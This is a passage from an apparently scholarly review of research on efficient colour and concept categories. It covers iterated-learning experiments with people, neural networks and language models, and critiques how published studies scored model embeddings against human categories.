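To reduce the influence of existing words, Imel and colleagues also analyzed 12 chains from a 2020 experiment by Carr, Smith, Culbertson and Kirby. The stimuli were 64 circles that combined eight sizes with eight angles of a line inside the circle. Participants could use four made-up labels. They trained on half of the circles and then labeled all of them. Each chain ended when two participants in a row gave identical answers, after 11 to 35 generations. Eight chains ended with categories based only on angle and two with categories based only on size. In the remaining two, the labels no longer distinguished anything.

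The IB model needs a measure of how similar the circles look. Imel and colleagues used

alpha × (difference in angle)² + (1 − alpha) × (difference in size)²,

and set alpha to 0.7, after testing which values made the chains look most efficient. With this setting, efficiency again improved over the generations, and in all but two chains the final system beat all its shuffled versions. The two chains that settled on size did not reach the curve.

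Imel and colleagues argue that a fixed alpha can't create a trend over time. But most chains moved from random labels to categories based on angle, so an alpha that favors angle makes the chains' final systems score better and the improvement look larger. Similarity judgments from people who had not learned the labels would be a safer basis for the measure, and Imel and colleagues plan to use them in future work.

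### Two meanings of simplicity

An earlier reanalysis of the color chains by Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues found that the systems became more informative as well as more like those of human languages. Carr and colleagues disagreed with one possible interpretation of this result, that learners value informativeness. In their experiments, a learner model biased toward simplicity fitted people's behavior better than one biased toward informativeness. They argued that simplicity can increase informativeness as a side effect, because simple categories tend to be compact and a listener learns more from a compact category.

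Simplicity in this argument differs from low complexity in the IB model. If speakers never vary the word they use for a meaning, IB complexity is just the entropy of the words, so scattered categories can score the same as compact ones. A learner who replaces scattered categories with coherent ones, while keeping the word frequencies the same, therefore raises accuracy without changing complexity. The change from the perverse two-word system for animals to *mammal* and *bird* is an example. A learner might make this change just because the sensible grouping is easier to remember.

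This weakens Imel and colleagues' conclusion that participants were not just minimizing complexity. They drew it because most chains ended with neither the simplest possible system nor the most informative one. The conclusion holds for IB complexity, since using a single word for everything would reduce it to zero. But the chains could still reflect a preference for categories that are easy to describe or remember.

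The design of the color experiment also helped keep complexity at an intermediate level. Complexity can't exceed 1 bit with two terms or 2.58 bits with six, the smallest and largest numbers of terms used, while WCS languages range from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. Participants also saw the same number of examples of each term, so a rare word couldn't drop out of the lessons by chance. Imel and colleagues acknowledge that the design may explain why learning did not lead to uninformative systems. They also suggest that people have a flexible bias toward informativeness, which may be weaker when they don't need to communicate.

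### Alternating learning and communication

In 2015, Simon Kirby and colleagues found that languages in simulations and laboratory experiments developed compositional structure, in which the parts of an expression contribute to its meaning, only when participants both learned the language from others and used it to communicate. Carlsson and colleagues applied the same idea to color words. Each generation in their model has one speaker network and one listener network, and goes through three phases:

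1. In the learning phase, the speaker learns from colors named by the previous speaker. The listener then learns to interpret the new speaker's words.
2. In the interaction phase, the two networks play Kågebäck and colleagues' game of reconstructing a color from its name, and both adjust to earn a higher reward.
3. In the transmission phase, the speaker names 300 randomly drawn chips for the next generation.

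The draws can repeat, so the next speaker never sees the whole system. If all 330 chips were equally likely, 300 draws would include only about 197 different ones on average.

Carlsson and colleagues ran the model 100 times at each of nine vocabulary limits (3 to 10 words, and 100 words). The final vocabularies had a median efficiency loss of 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the randomly generated vocabularies that had proved more efficient than real languages. All the final vocabularies were within the WCS range of complexity, even when the networks had 100 words available.

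The researchers then removed one part of the process at a time. Without the interaction phase, the vocabularies were still efficient but often simpler than human ones, and about 6 percent ended with a single category for all colors. Removing later generations leaves only the communication game, which had often produced vocabularies that were too complex. These results suggest that learning makes vocabularies simpler and communication makes them more complex. Because the comparison rests mainly on complexity, it is weaker evidence that either process alone would misplace category boundaries.

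The shift toward simplicity can happen without a preference for simple systems, because rare words can be lost by chance. A word that speakers use 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 300. If its frequency stayed the same for 50 generations, it would have a 92 percent chance of being absent from at least one generation's sample. The next speaker would then have no example of the word and probably wouldn't use it. Communication can counteract such losses because the networks receive more reward when they distinguish more colors.

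Carlsson and colleagues also started the model from 302 of the random vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any human language. The vocabularies' average distance (gNID) from the closest WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, while their median efficiency loss fell only from 0.09 to 0.07. Because efficiency improved only slightly, something other than the IB score must have made the categories more human-like.

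The need distribution may be part of the explanation. The model draws colors from a distribution inferred from the names in the WCS, so networks in every phase train more on colors that WCS speakers name consistently. Repeating the simulation with all chips equally likely would show how much this matters.

The model accounts for languages with three color terms better than the IB theory does. Its three-word vocabularies fell into two groups. The larger group resembled real three-term languages, and the smaller one resembled the theoretical optimum, which no surveyed language has. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that real languages have reached a good solution that cultural evolution finds more easily than the best one. If so, the mismatch between the theory and the simplest real color vocabularies reflects how languages evolve, though inaccuracies in CIELAB could still contribute to it.

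### Efficiency along the learner's path

A vocabulary could also be efficient at every stage of learning, not only once a speaker has mastered it. Gyevnar and colleagues tested this with simulated learners rather than children. Each learner was a self-organizing map, a 13-by-13 grid of cells that store colors with their names. When the map receives a named color, it changes the most similar cell and the cells around it, and the area it changes shrinks during training. In earlier work, maps of this kind had made some of the same errors as children, such as using a color word too broadly.

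Gyevnar and colleagues trained 50 maps on each WCS language. Each map began with effectively one word and added distinctions as it saw more examples. The maps' vocabularies stayed close to the IB curve throughout training, even when the researchers shifted a language's names around the hue circle to make it as inefficient as possible. The maps learned these shifted languages about one standard deviation less accurately and somewhat more slowly. For both real and shifted languages, the vocabularies the maps learned were closer to the curve than the ones they were taught.

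Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that learning alone could explain why color naming is efficient. They attribute this to a match between the learner's idea of which colors are similar and the speaker's meanings. When the two match, a learner who generalizes to similar colors solves the same compression problem as a speaker who wants to be understood.

In this simulation, however, the maps learn from CIELAB coordinates, and the IB model also uses CIELAB similarity to score them. The maps also learn from a complete adult language, which supplies the number of words and their approximate positions. Gyevnar and colleagues did not pass a map's vocabulary on to further maps, so the simulation doesn't show whether learning alone would preserve those words over many generations. In Carlsson and colleagues' model, learning alone often failed to preserve the vocabulary.

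The maps also learned optimal systems better than real ones when the optimal systems were no more complex than real languages, so difficulty of learning can't explain why languages fall slightly short of the curve. Optimal systems with complexity above about 2.5 bits were much harder to learn, which might explain why few languages have them. But the maps have trouble learning large vocabularies because they make neighboring cells similar, and children may not have the same limitation.

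### Convex categories and ease of learning

Many color categories are close to convex, without gaps between their members. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed convexity as a universal property of color terms, and Gerhard Jäger found support for it in the World Color Survey. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that such universals arise because languages tend to have words for meanings that are easier to learn.

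They distinguish this explanation from the argument that universals help children by ruling out possible meanings. Any restriction would do that, including many that no language follows, so that argument can't explain why languages have convex categories in particular. The ease-of-learning explanation makes the more specific prediction that learners should acquire convex categories faster or more accurately than non-convex ones.

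Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tested the prediction in 2020 by creating many artificial systems that each divided the CIELAB color space into seven categories. They measured convexity in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues later did for their agents. They trained neural networks to name colors and tested them on colors they had not seen. The networks were more accurate on more convex systems, and convexity predicted accuracy better than other simple geometric properties did. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also cite studies in which adults and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones. The baboon result is especially useful because baboons can't have acquired the preference from human words.

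However, many color-naming systems that are easy to learn don't resemble human ones. Carlsson and colleagues divided the color chart into vertical strips, so that only hue determined a color's name. These systems were about as convex as real ones, and a network learned them at least as well, but they were not especially efficient. The random vocabularies that resemble no human language were also convex and easy to learn. Convexity therefore rules out scattered categories but doesn't determine where the boundaries between compact ones lie.

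In their 2026 review, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that efficiency distinguishes real color systems from hypothetical ones better than convexity does, and that convexity adds little once efficiency is known. But the two are closely correlated, and efficiency may predict which systems exist without being the cause. Languages could be efficient because learners prefer systems that happen to be efficient.

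### Tests that separate the explanations

The chains with colors and circles became efficient even though the people in them never communicated. This counts against the idea that efficiency comes only from communication, at least for small vocabularies in the laboratory.

If learners favored informativeness for its own sake, they should sometimes produce a language more informative than the one they were taught. Gyevnar and colleagues looked for such cases in their simulations and found none, but their maps had no such bias built in, so this is weak evidence about people. In a 2012 experiment, learners appeared to make an artificial language more informative by changing how they used case markers, which show who is doing what to whom. Kenny Smith and Jennifer Culbertson later failed to replicate the result. They also found that people made case marking efficient when they used the language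 to communicate, but not when they only learned it. This supports the view that informativeness comes from communication, although grammatical markers may differ from color categories in this respect.

Another test would use domains in which learners and speakers represent things differently, and Gyevnar and colleagues give number as an example. Models of number-word learning often assume that children keep track of a few separate objects, whereas the IB model of grammatical number assumes a rough sense of quantity. If both assumptions are right, learners should skip some efficient systems, such as those with a form for "a few". An account based on learning alone would then predict less efficient systems for number than for color.

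Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik think that most existing studies show only that a process could produce a universal, not that the universal depends on it. To find out which processes are necessary, they propose an experiment in stages, where researchers could compare the vocabulary before and after each stage. People would first learn a new vocabulary, then use it with a partner in a game that controls how often each meaning comes up, and finally teach it to someone else. Adults would still bring preferences from their own languages, so Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recommend running the same tests on artificial learners. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, have already adapted iterated learning to language models.

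Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also suggest warping or rotating the color space in simulations while keeping everything else the same. This would show whether human-like categories depend on the shape of the space, which the existing simulations all take from CIELAB.

Imel and colleagues predict that adding communication to chains of human learners would bring the category systems closer to the IB curve and perhaps make them more complex. If complexity rose but the distance from the curve stayed the same, communication would mainly determine how many distinctions a language makes, and learning alone could account for the language's efficiency.

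## Language models that name colors and pass on invented color words

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in human text, and nobody trains them to make their categories efficient. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked whether language models name colors efficiently anyway, and whether chains of them turn random color terms into efficient ones, as chains of people do. The study began with two models and had grown to 39 when it appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference.

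### Naming 330 colors in English

A text-only model can't see a color chip, so Imel and Zaslavsky described each of the 330 WCS chips by its sRGB coordinates, three numbers between 0 and 1 for the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen needs to show the color. A strong red, for example, is roughly [0.74, 0.13, 0.20]. The researchers gave the model the coordinates, asked what color this was, and allowed 14 answers, from *red* and *blue* to *peach*, *lavender* and *maroon*. Each term is the most common name for some part of the chart in Lindsey and Brown's English data. The models named one chip at a time, in random order, without access to their earlier answers. Models that accept images also named the chips from colored squares.

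The models come from six families: Gemini (1.5 and 2.0), Gemma 3, Llama (3.1 to 3.3), Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and the much older GPT-2. Their known sizes range from 0.2 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Many appear both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests.

Google's interface can restrict Gemini's answers to a list. For the other models, Imel and Zaslavsky calculated the probability of each of the 14 terms as a continuation of the prompt. The paper's reported settings leave some room for chance in the choice of term, but in a December 2025 talk Imel and Zaslavsky describe always taking the most probable one. Either way, a single run gives one name per chip, so the models' categories have hard edges. Complexity then equals the entropy of the names and can't exceed log₂ 14, or 3.81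 bits. The study therefore doesn't test whether models have soft categories like people's, although Imel and Zaslavsky could have tested this for the open models using the probabilities of all 14 terms.

Many base models and some small instruction-tuned ones produced no coherent categories. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally had vocabularies that were more complex and more like English. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came closest to English. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were reasonably similar to English, with comparable complexity and accuracy, but some instruction-tuned models of around 15 billion parameters fell well short. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since Llama 3.3 has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma model that matched English better.

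The workshop version of the study, which covered only two models, gives exact scores, averaged over ten runs. Higher similarity is better.

| Model and input | Efficiency loss | Similarity to optimal system | Similarity to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, coordinates | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coordinates | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, images | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

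Llama has the lowest efficiency loss, but its vocabulary is the least like English because it makes fewer distinctions. All three losses look high compared with the average of 0.18 for human languages in the 2018 study. Hard boundaries may account for part of the difference, since soft boundaries lower complexity. The two studies may also have scaled the loss differently.

Some models that failed to match English still had orderly categories. The instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B and a small Qwen model that named the chips from images both had categories that resembled the color system of Mayoruna, one of the WCS languages. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have a human-like sense of color categories without having mastered the English ones. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because most of the random vocabularies that Carlsson and colleagues generated from compact categories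 also resembled some WCS language.

### What the models know about color coordinates

Color names and screen coordinates often appear together online, for example in web design, so a model could name colors well because it has read many such pairs. In the workshop version, Imel and Zaslavsky changed the coordinates by amounts too small for people to notice, and the results stayed the same. This rules out a model that recalls only exact coordinates, but not one that has learned roughly which coordinates go with which names.

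Another test replaced the sRGB coordinates with CIELAB coordinates. The four best models all did worse, and their categories became much noisier. Distances in CIELAB match perceived differences between colors better than distances in sRGB do, so a model that worked out categories from the numbers alone should have done at least as well. The models seem to rely on what they have learned about sRGB values in particular.

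The developers of Olmo 2 32B released copies of the base model from different points in its training, which give a clue to when this knowledge becomes usable. In the first stage, the model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and its similarity to English rose only slightly toward the end. The similarity then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of the second stage, which used selected text that included instructions and answers. The base model had probably already absorbed much of the relevant knowledge, and the second stage made it easier to draw out with a question. For this test, Imel and Zaslavsky also told the model that the numbers were RGB values, because the hint could improve its answers.

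Giving a model an image of a color instead of its coordinates did not improve the match with English once the model's vocabulary was good, with a complexity above about 3 bits.

### A chain of prompts

A model that has read millions of English color names could reproduce efficient categories simply by imitating English. To look for a preference of the model's own, Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the English names with invented ones and copied the design of the human color chains. They call the method iterated in-context language learning. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A chain works as follows:

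1. The first prompt pairs colors with invented terms, such as *Tovo*, *Feglu* and *Mib*, at random. Chains allow 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 14 terms, and the prompt contains six times as many examples as terms. For chains with up to six terms, the random pairs come from the human experiment.
2. As a check, the model labels the colors in the examples again, with the examples still in view.
3. The model labels all 330 chips one at a time. Each prompt contains all the examples, the model's ten most recent answers and the next chip.
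4. The researchers draw a new set of examples at random from these 330 answers and put it in the next generation's prompt.

The chain stops after 13 generations, or earlier if two generations in a row use one term for everything. The prompts call the coordinates "features" and never mention color. Every generation uses the same model, which receives nothing from the previous generation except the new examples.

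Imel and Zaslavsky ran the main experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, which had all done well at naming colors in English. With all four models, the random systems became more efficient over the generations and more like both the optimal systems and human languages. The systems approached the IB curve after about four generations, roughly as the human chains did.

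The models differed in how many distinctions they kept. Gemini's final systems covered about the same range of complexity as the WCS languages and the human chains. For example, one system with four terms was most like Mayoruna, and another with 14 terms was most like Chiquitano. The other three models mostly ended at the low end of the human range. Many of their chains first became more complex as they approached the curve, then became simpler as the model merged terms, while staying close to the curve.

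With 14 terms, most of the models fell to low complexity almost immediately. They had to use 84 examples at once and often failed the check in step 2. Gemini sometimes reached 80 percent and the other three never did, whereas all four usually reached it with two to six terms. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from how well they use a long list of examples rather than from which categories they prefer.

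Imel and Zaslavsky ran 20 chains with four smaller instruction-tuned models, of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Nineteen chains ended with a single term for all colors, and the other ended with two.

### Does Gemini prefer efficient categories?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficiency and do not merely imitate their training data. The invented terms are good evidence against direct imitation of English color words, because no text links *Feglu* to a color. But if Gemini recognizes the coordinates as colors, it can still use what it knows about colors to group the examples into familiar categories, and use *Feglu* for something like *green*. The human chains have the same weakness, because people can also rely on color categories they already know.

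Two of Imel and Zaslavsky's controls test whether the categories suit human color perception. In the first, they shifted each final system around the hue circle, as the 2018 study did with real languages. Gemini's systems became significantly less efficient and less like human ones, which shows that the categories' original positions suit human color perception better than the shifted ones. Either a preference for efficiency or knowledge of human color categories could explain this result.

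The second control tests whether the sRGB coordinates alone could explain the results. Similar colors have similar coordinates, so even a crude learner that groups similar numbers would produce compact color categories. Imel and Zaslavsky ran chains in which a simple program replaced the model and gave each chip the label of the example with the closest coordinates. Gemini's systems were significantly more efficient than the program's, and more similar both to the optimal systems and to human languages. Gemini must therefore be using something beyond closeness in sRGB. The open models' systems were significantly less similar than the program's to both the optimal systems and human languages. Imel and Zaslavsky made this comparison only with 14 terms, where the models had the most trouble with the examples, so it gives little evidence about how the open models behave with small vocabularies.

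A separate experiment with Gemini suggests that its knowledge of color matters a great deal. Imel and Zaslavsky used 64 circles much like those in the human chains. When they described each circle by two numbers, for its size and the angle of its inner line, Gemini had difficulty with the task. They suggest that no text online would let a model connect these numbers with what a circle looks like. If so, the success with color coordinates depends on text that connects the coordinates with what colors look like, and a general preference for efficient categories would not be enough by itself.

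Gemini did better when it saw pictures of the circles. Over the generations, its categories became more compact. They depended on both size and angle, whereas the categories in most human chains came to depend on only one. Gemini can organize an unfamiliar set of images, but not necessarily in the way people do. Imel and Zaslavsky show only a sample of these chains and do not score their efficiency.

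A preference for simple answers could explain much of what the other three models did. A system that uses one term for everything has an efficiency loss of 0, so a chain can improve its efficiency just by losing words. Rare terms can also disappear by chance, as in Carlsson and colleagues' simulations. In a six-term chain, a term that covers 5 percent of the chips has roughly a 15 percent chance of not appearing in the next 36 examples.

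But a bias toward simplicity doesn't fully explain these results. A model with only that bias would not have made its system more complex in the early generations, as many of these chains did, or produced Gemini's richer vocabularies. Chance loss of terms can't explain the differences between the four models either, because all of them faced the same risk of it.

The complexity of the final systems also depends on whether the prompt includes the model's recent answers. When Imel and Zaslavsky left them out, chains collapsed to trivial systems more often. Including ten answers reduced these collapses, and including 20 or 50 made no significant difference. The ten answers are meant to imitate a person's short-term memory, but they also encourage the model to answer consistently.

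People can also lose distinctions as they pass on a language, so the drift of Gemma, Llama and Qwen toward fewer terms does not by itself set them apart from human learners. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith in which people passed on an invented language for 27 meanings. When nothing was filtered out, the language shrank from 27 distinct signals to between two and five within ten generations. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from each set of examples, about 16 signals survived.

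Other work supports the idea that models simplify what they pass on. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats repeated training on a model's own output as a form of iterated learning. By the tenth generation, word forms had become more regular and grammatical constructions less varied. The paper attributes this to a preference for simplicity combined with the limited sample each generation receives. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses embeddings to argue that language models compress concepts more than people do.

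Gemini's chains are good evidence that a language model can reorganize random labels into human-like color categories, but much weaker evidence that a preference for efficiency causes it to do so. A better test would change the coordinates by a fixed rule, so that similar colors still had similar numbers but the numbers no longer looked like familiar sRGB values. If Gemini still produced categories that suited human color perception, remembered color values could not explain the result.

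### Newer models that name colors from images

All four models in the main chains date from 2024 or early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are several generations newer, and nobody appears to have repeated the chains with them. Imel and Zaslavsky say the ability to beat the simple program emerges only in the most advanced models. Since only Gemini had this ability, and Google has not disclosed that model's size, the pattern could have changed.

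The closest follow-up, *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025), tested only naming. It used open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answer questions about images, some of which, such as GLM4.1V and MiniCPM-V 4.5, are newer than the models in the chains. On 111 chips that people name consistently, the models gave the human name 83 to 100 percent of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two mathematical models of human color naming 64 to 83 percent of the time. The lower agreement suggests that the vision-language models have more trouble with less typical colors, though some of the disagreement could be due to errors in the mathematical models.

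Gomez-Villa and colleagues' main experiment asked each model to name 957 colors freely, 100 times each. The repetition shows how consistently a model names each color, which a single answer cannot. GLM4.1V had 30 names that it gave to at least one color in at least half of its answers, and 24 that it gave to at least one color every time. For Qwen 2.5, the numbers were 14 and 2, so some models are much less consistent than others. Gomez-Villa and colleagues did not calculate IB scores, but such data could show whether models are inconsistent about the same colors as people are.

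### Color inside language models

A model could choose human-like color names but represent the colors quite differently internally. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, studied the internal vectors of six models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They gave the models color descriptions written by people, such as "dark green", and compared the similarities between the vectors for these descriptions with the similarities between the colors in CIELAB. Their score is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

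In samples of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in an early layer and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. At their peak, descriptions that contained a basic color term matched CIELAB three to four times as well as those that did not. Some mismatch is inevitable because people often give different colors the same name, and the model then cannot tell them apart.

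A model's internal vectors can contain color information even when their overall match with CIELAB is weak. Loyola and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these vectors, and one distinguished warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. They argue that such classifiers do best in the layers that match CIELAB best, and report a correlation of 0.70 for one model and task. But this was one of 120 correlations, only 12.5 percent of which were statistically significant. A model's match with CIELAB is therefore an unreliable guide to what it can do with color.

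These results are also compatible with the human-like naming of the larger models. Loyola and colleagues studied models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and presented colors to them by name. Imel and Zaslavsky presented colors as coordinates, and their best models were larger or of undisclosed size.

### Color inside vision models

CIELAB describes how different two colors look, but not how people group colors. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared 11 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector, with COLIBRI, a model of human color categories. COLIBRI has 86 categories fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, and a color can belong to several of them to different degrees. Igali and Shamoi showed the encoders the 330 World Color Survey (WCS) chips as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

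They first correlated the distances between an encoder's vectors with the distances between the same colors in COLIBRI. Since COLIBRI and CIELAB overlap, they also calculated how much of this match remains after taking CIELAB into account:

(ρ_mf − ρ_ml × ρ_fl) / √[(1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²)].

Here m stands for the encoder, f for COLIBRI and l for CIELAB, and each ρ is the correlation between two sets of distances. If an encoder correlates at 0.6 with both COLIBRI and CIELAB, and these correlate with each other at 0.7, the encoder's partial correlation with COLIBRI, controlling for CIELAB, is about 0.32. In a third test, Igali and Shamoi sorted the vectors into clusters and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with COLIBRI's main categories.

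The table gives the results for the shaded spheres.

| What the encoder learned to do | Encoders | Match with COLIBRI | Match beyond CIELAB | Cluster match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct hidden parts of images | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.32–0.36 |
| Learn from images without labels (DINOv2) | 2 | 0.55–0.58 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.28–0.35 |
| Match images with text | 5 | 0.44–0.56 | −0.03–0.28 | 0.27–0.34 |
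| Classify images | 2 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.16–0.24 | 0.29–0.33 |

The clusters hardly distinguish the encoders, but the finer measures do. On those, the two masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of images and never trained on words, match human categories much better than the encoders that learned from captions. In the caption-trained encoders, the match declined from the first layers to the last, much as it did in the text models. Igali and Shamoi point out that the encoders also differ in data, size and training details, so the learning task may not be the cause.

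COLIBRI may also favor the masked autoencoders because it calculates a color's categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which come directly from the pixels' red, green and blue values. A network trained to reconstruct pixels is likely to preserve those values. Igali and Shamoi account for CIELAB distances, but not for distances in hue, saturation and intensity. The masked autoencoders' apparently closer match with human categories could therefore be partly a closer match with pixel values.

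Igali and Shamoi came closest to testing color naming when they trained simple classifiers to predict, from the encoders' vectors, which of 11 color terms people had given to the main object in a photograph and which to the background. The caption-trained encoders did best on the object, while the masked autoencoders did best on the background. People usually name the color of an object, so the encoders whose vectors best match human color categories are not the best at supplying the name a person would want.

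## Language-model embeddings scored against human categories

Most words have no counterpart to the CIELAB color space, so in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani, Liron Soffer, Dan Jurafsky, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv used the vectors inside language models instead. They scored the models' own groupings of words and ordinary human categories, such as *bird* and *fruit*, in the same vector space. The models' groupings scored better, and the researchers concluded that language models compress meaning aggressively while people keep richer but less efficient categories. The study first appeared in 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026.

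### Three classic data sets

Shani and colleagues digitized the results of three psychological studies in which people judged typicality, or how good an example of a category each item is.

| Study | Items | Categories | Good example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch (1973) | 48 | 8 | robin (bird) | bat (bird) |
| Rosch (1975) | 552 | 10 | orange (fruit) | squash (fruit) |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) | 449 | 18 | dress (clothing) | bandaid (clothing) |

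Together the studies cover 1,049 items. The paper reports 34 categories, though the three separate counts add up to 36. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg studied categories with fuzzy boundaries, so they also recorded how confident people were that an item belonged to its category at all.

Shani and colleagues took embeddings from more than 40 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, most of them from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi, Mistral and BERT families. They mainly used static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before any other computation, because the people in the original studies also judged words without context. A static embedding is the same for every sense of a word, so *bat* has one vector for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. They also analyzed contextual embeddings, which a model computes in its later layers.

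### How well the clusters match the categories

Shani and colleagues grouped a model's vectors using k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories and averaged the results over 100 random starts.

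They compared the clusters with the human categories by adjusted mutual information:

AMI = [I(U;V) − E] / [max{H(U), H(V)} − E].

U is an item's human category, V is its cluster, and E is the information that random groupings of the same sizes would share on average. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Without the correction for chance, the score would equal 1 minus the normalized information distance that the color studies used.

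The main text reports an average AMI of about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. But the paper's own appendix lists much lower values for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
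| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The highest AMI for any of the 33 models in the appendix is 0.29, so their average can't be 0.45. With two large categories of equal size, an AMI of 0.45 means the clusters sort about 87 percent of items correctly, while an AMI of 0.1 means 68 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The appendix also lists negative values for normalized mutual information, a measure that is not corrected for chance and can't fall below zero. Perhaps Shani and colleagues subtracted a random baseline from that column.

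An independent replication supports the lower figures. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested eight models on the same words with a related clustering method. Static embeddings had an AMI between 0.06 and 0.12, while contextual embeddings peaked between 0.30 and 0.49. Language models therefore represent broad human categories to a moderate degree, but mostly in the vectors they compute from context.

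Shani and colleagues found that BERT-large matches human categories better than models 200 times its size. BERT is an encoder, which learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. Most of the other models are decoders, which learn to predict the next word. Encoders also agreed more closely with human categories when the researchers compared model families with matched training data (GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5). The researchers suggest that understanding and generating language may rely on different kinds of representation.

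But part of BERT's advantage could come from how it splits words. BERT splits each item into 1.65 tokens on average, compared with 2.19 for Llama and 2.35 for Mistral. The vector for a split word is the average of the vectors for its parts, and those parts may have little to do with the word's meaning. Shani and colleagues argue that tokenization alone can't explain the differences between models, because most of the models' vocabularies overlap substantially. However, vocabulary overlap doesn't measure how often each model splits these particular words, and BERT's vocabulary overlaps least with the others. Still, splitting isn't the whole explanation, because DeBERTa splits words more than Llama does and has the highest AMI in the table.

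### Typicality in the vectors

A model could put robins and penguins in the same cluster without representing a robin as the better example of a bird. To test for typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vector for each item and the vector for its category name. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction. They then correlated these similarities with the human typicality ratings.

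The table gives rank correlations for the two larger data sets. "Best layer" is the layer whose clusters matched the human categories most closely. GloVe and word2vec are older systems with only one fixed vector per word, so they have no layers to choose from.

| Model | Static, Rosch (1975) | Static, McCloskey and Glucksberg | Best layer, Rosch (1975) | Best layer, McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
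| word2vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.35 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.09 | −0.10 |

The direction of these correlations is not entirely clear. According to the paper's caption, a higher human score means a less typical item, so positive correlations would mean disagreement between the models and people. The researchers probably reversed the scores before computing the correlations, since other studies also find positive correlations for word2vec and GloVe.

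The large models do worse than word2vec and GloVe, so a simple lack of information about birds or fruit is unlikely to be the reason. A static embedding in a large model only has to supply a useful input to the layers above it, which doesn't require placing *robin* close to *bird*. Contextual embeddings mostly do no better, even in the layers that match human categories best.

The way Shani and colleagues calculated correlations may also hide some agreement. Their cutoffs for statistical significance correspond to samples of 552 and 449, which suggests that they ranked all the items in a data set together. Birds would then be ranked against carpenter's tools, even though birds may generally have higher similarity to their category name. Bolik and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating a separate correlation for each category, and still found values that varied around zero.

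Bolik and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders would give a better measure of similarity. These describe each vector by a small set of active features chosen from thousands, and the researchers measured the similarity of two words by the share of active features they have in common. This measure usually matched human categories slightly less well than cosine similarity did, and it matched typicality no better. The active features also depend heavily on context, so they are not a stable list of an object's properties. When the researchers added adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", between 20 and 60 percent of the features active for the noun alone typically disappeared.

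### The score and its results

For the main comparison, Shani and colleagues used the score

L = I(X;C) + beta × D,

where lower is better and beta is 1. X is the item and C is its cluster or category. If there are N items and n(c) of them belong to cluster c, the two terms are

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n(c) log₂ n(c)

D = (1/N) Σ ‖x − center of x's cluster‖².

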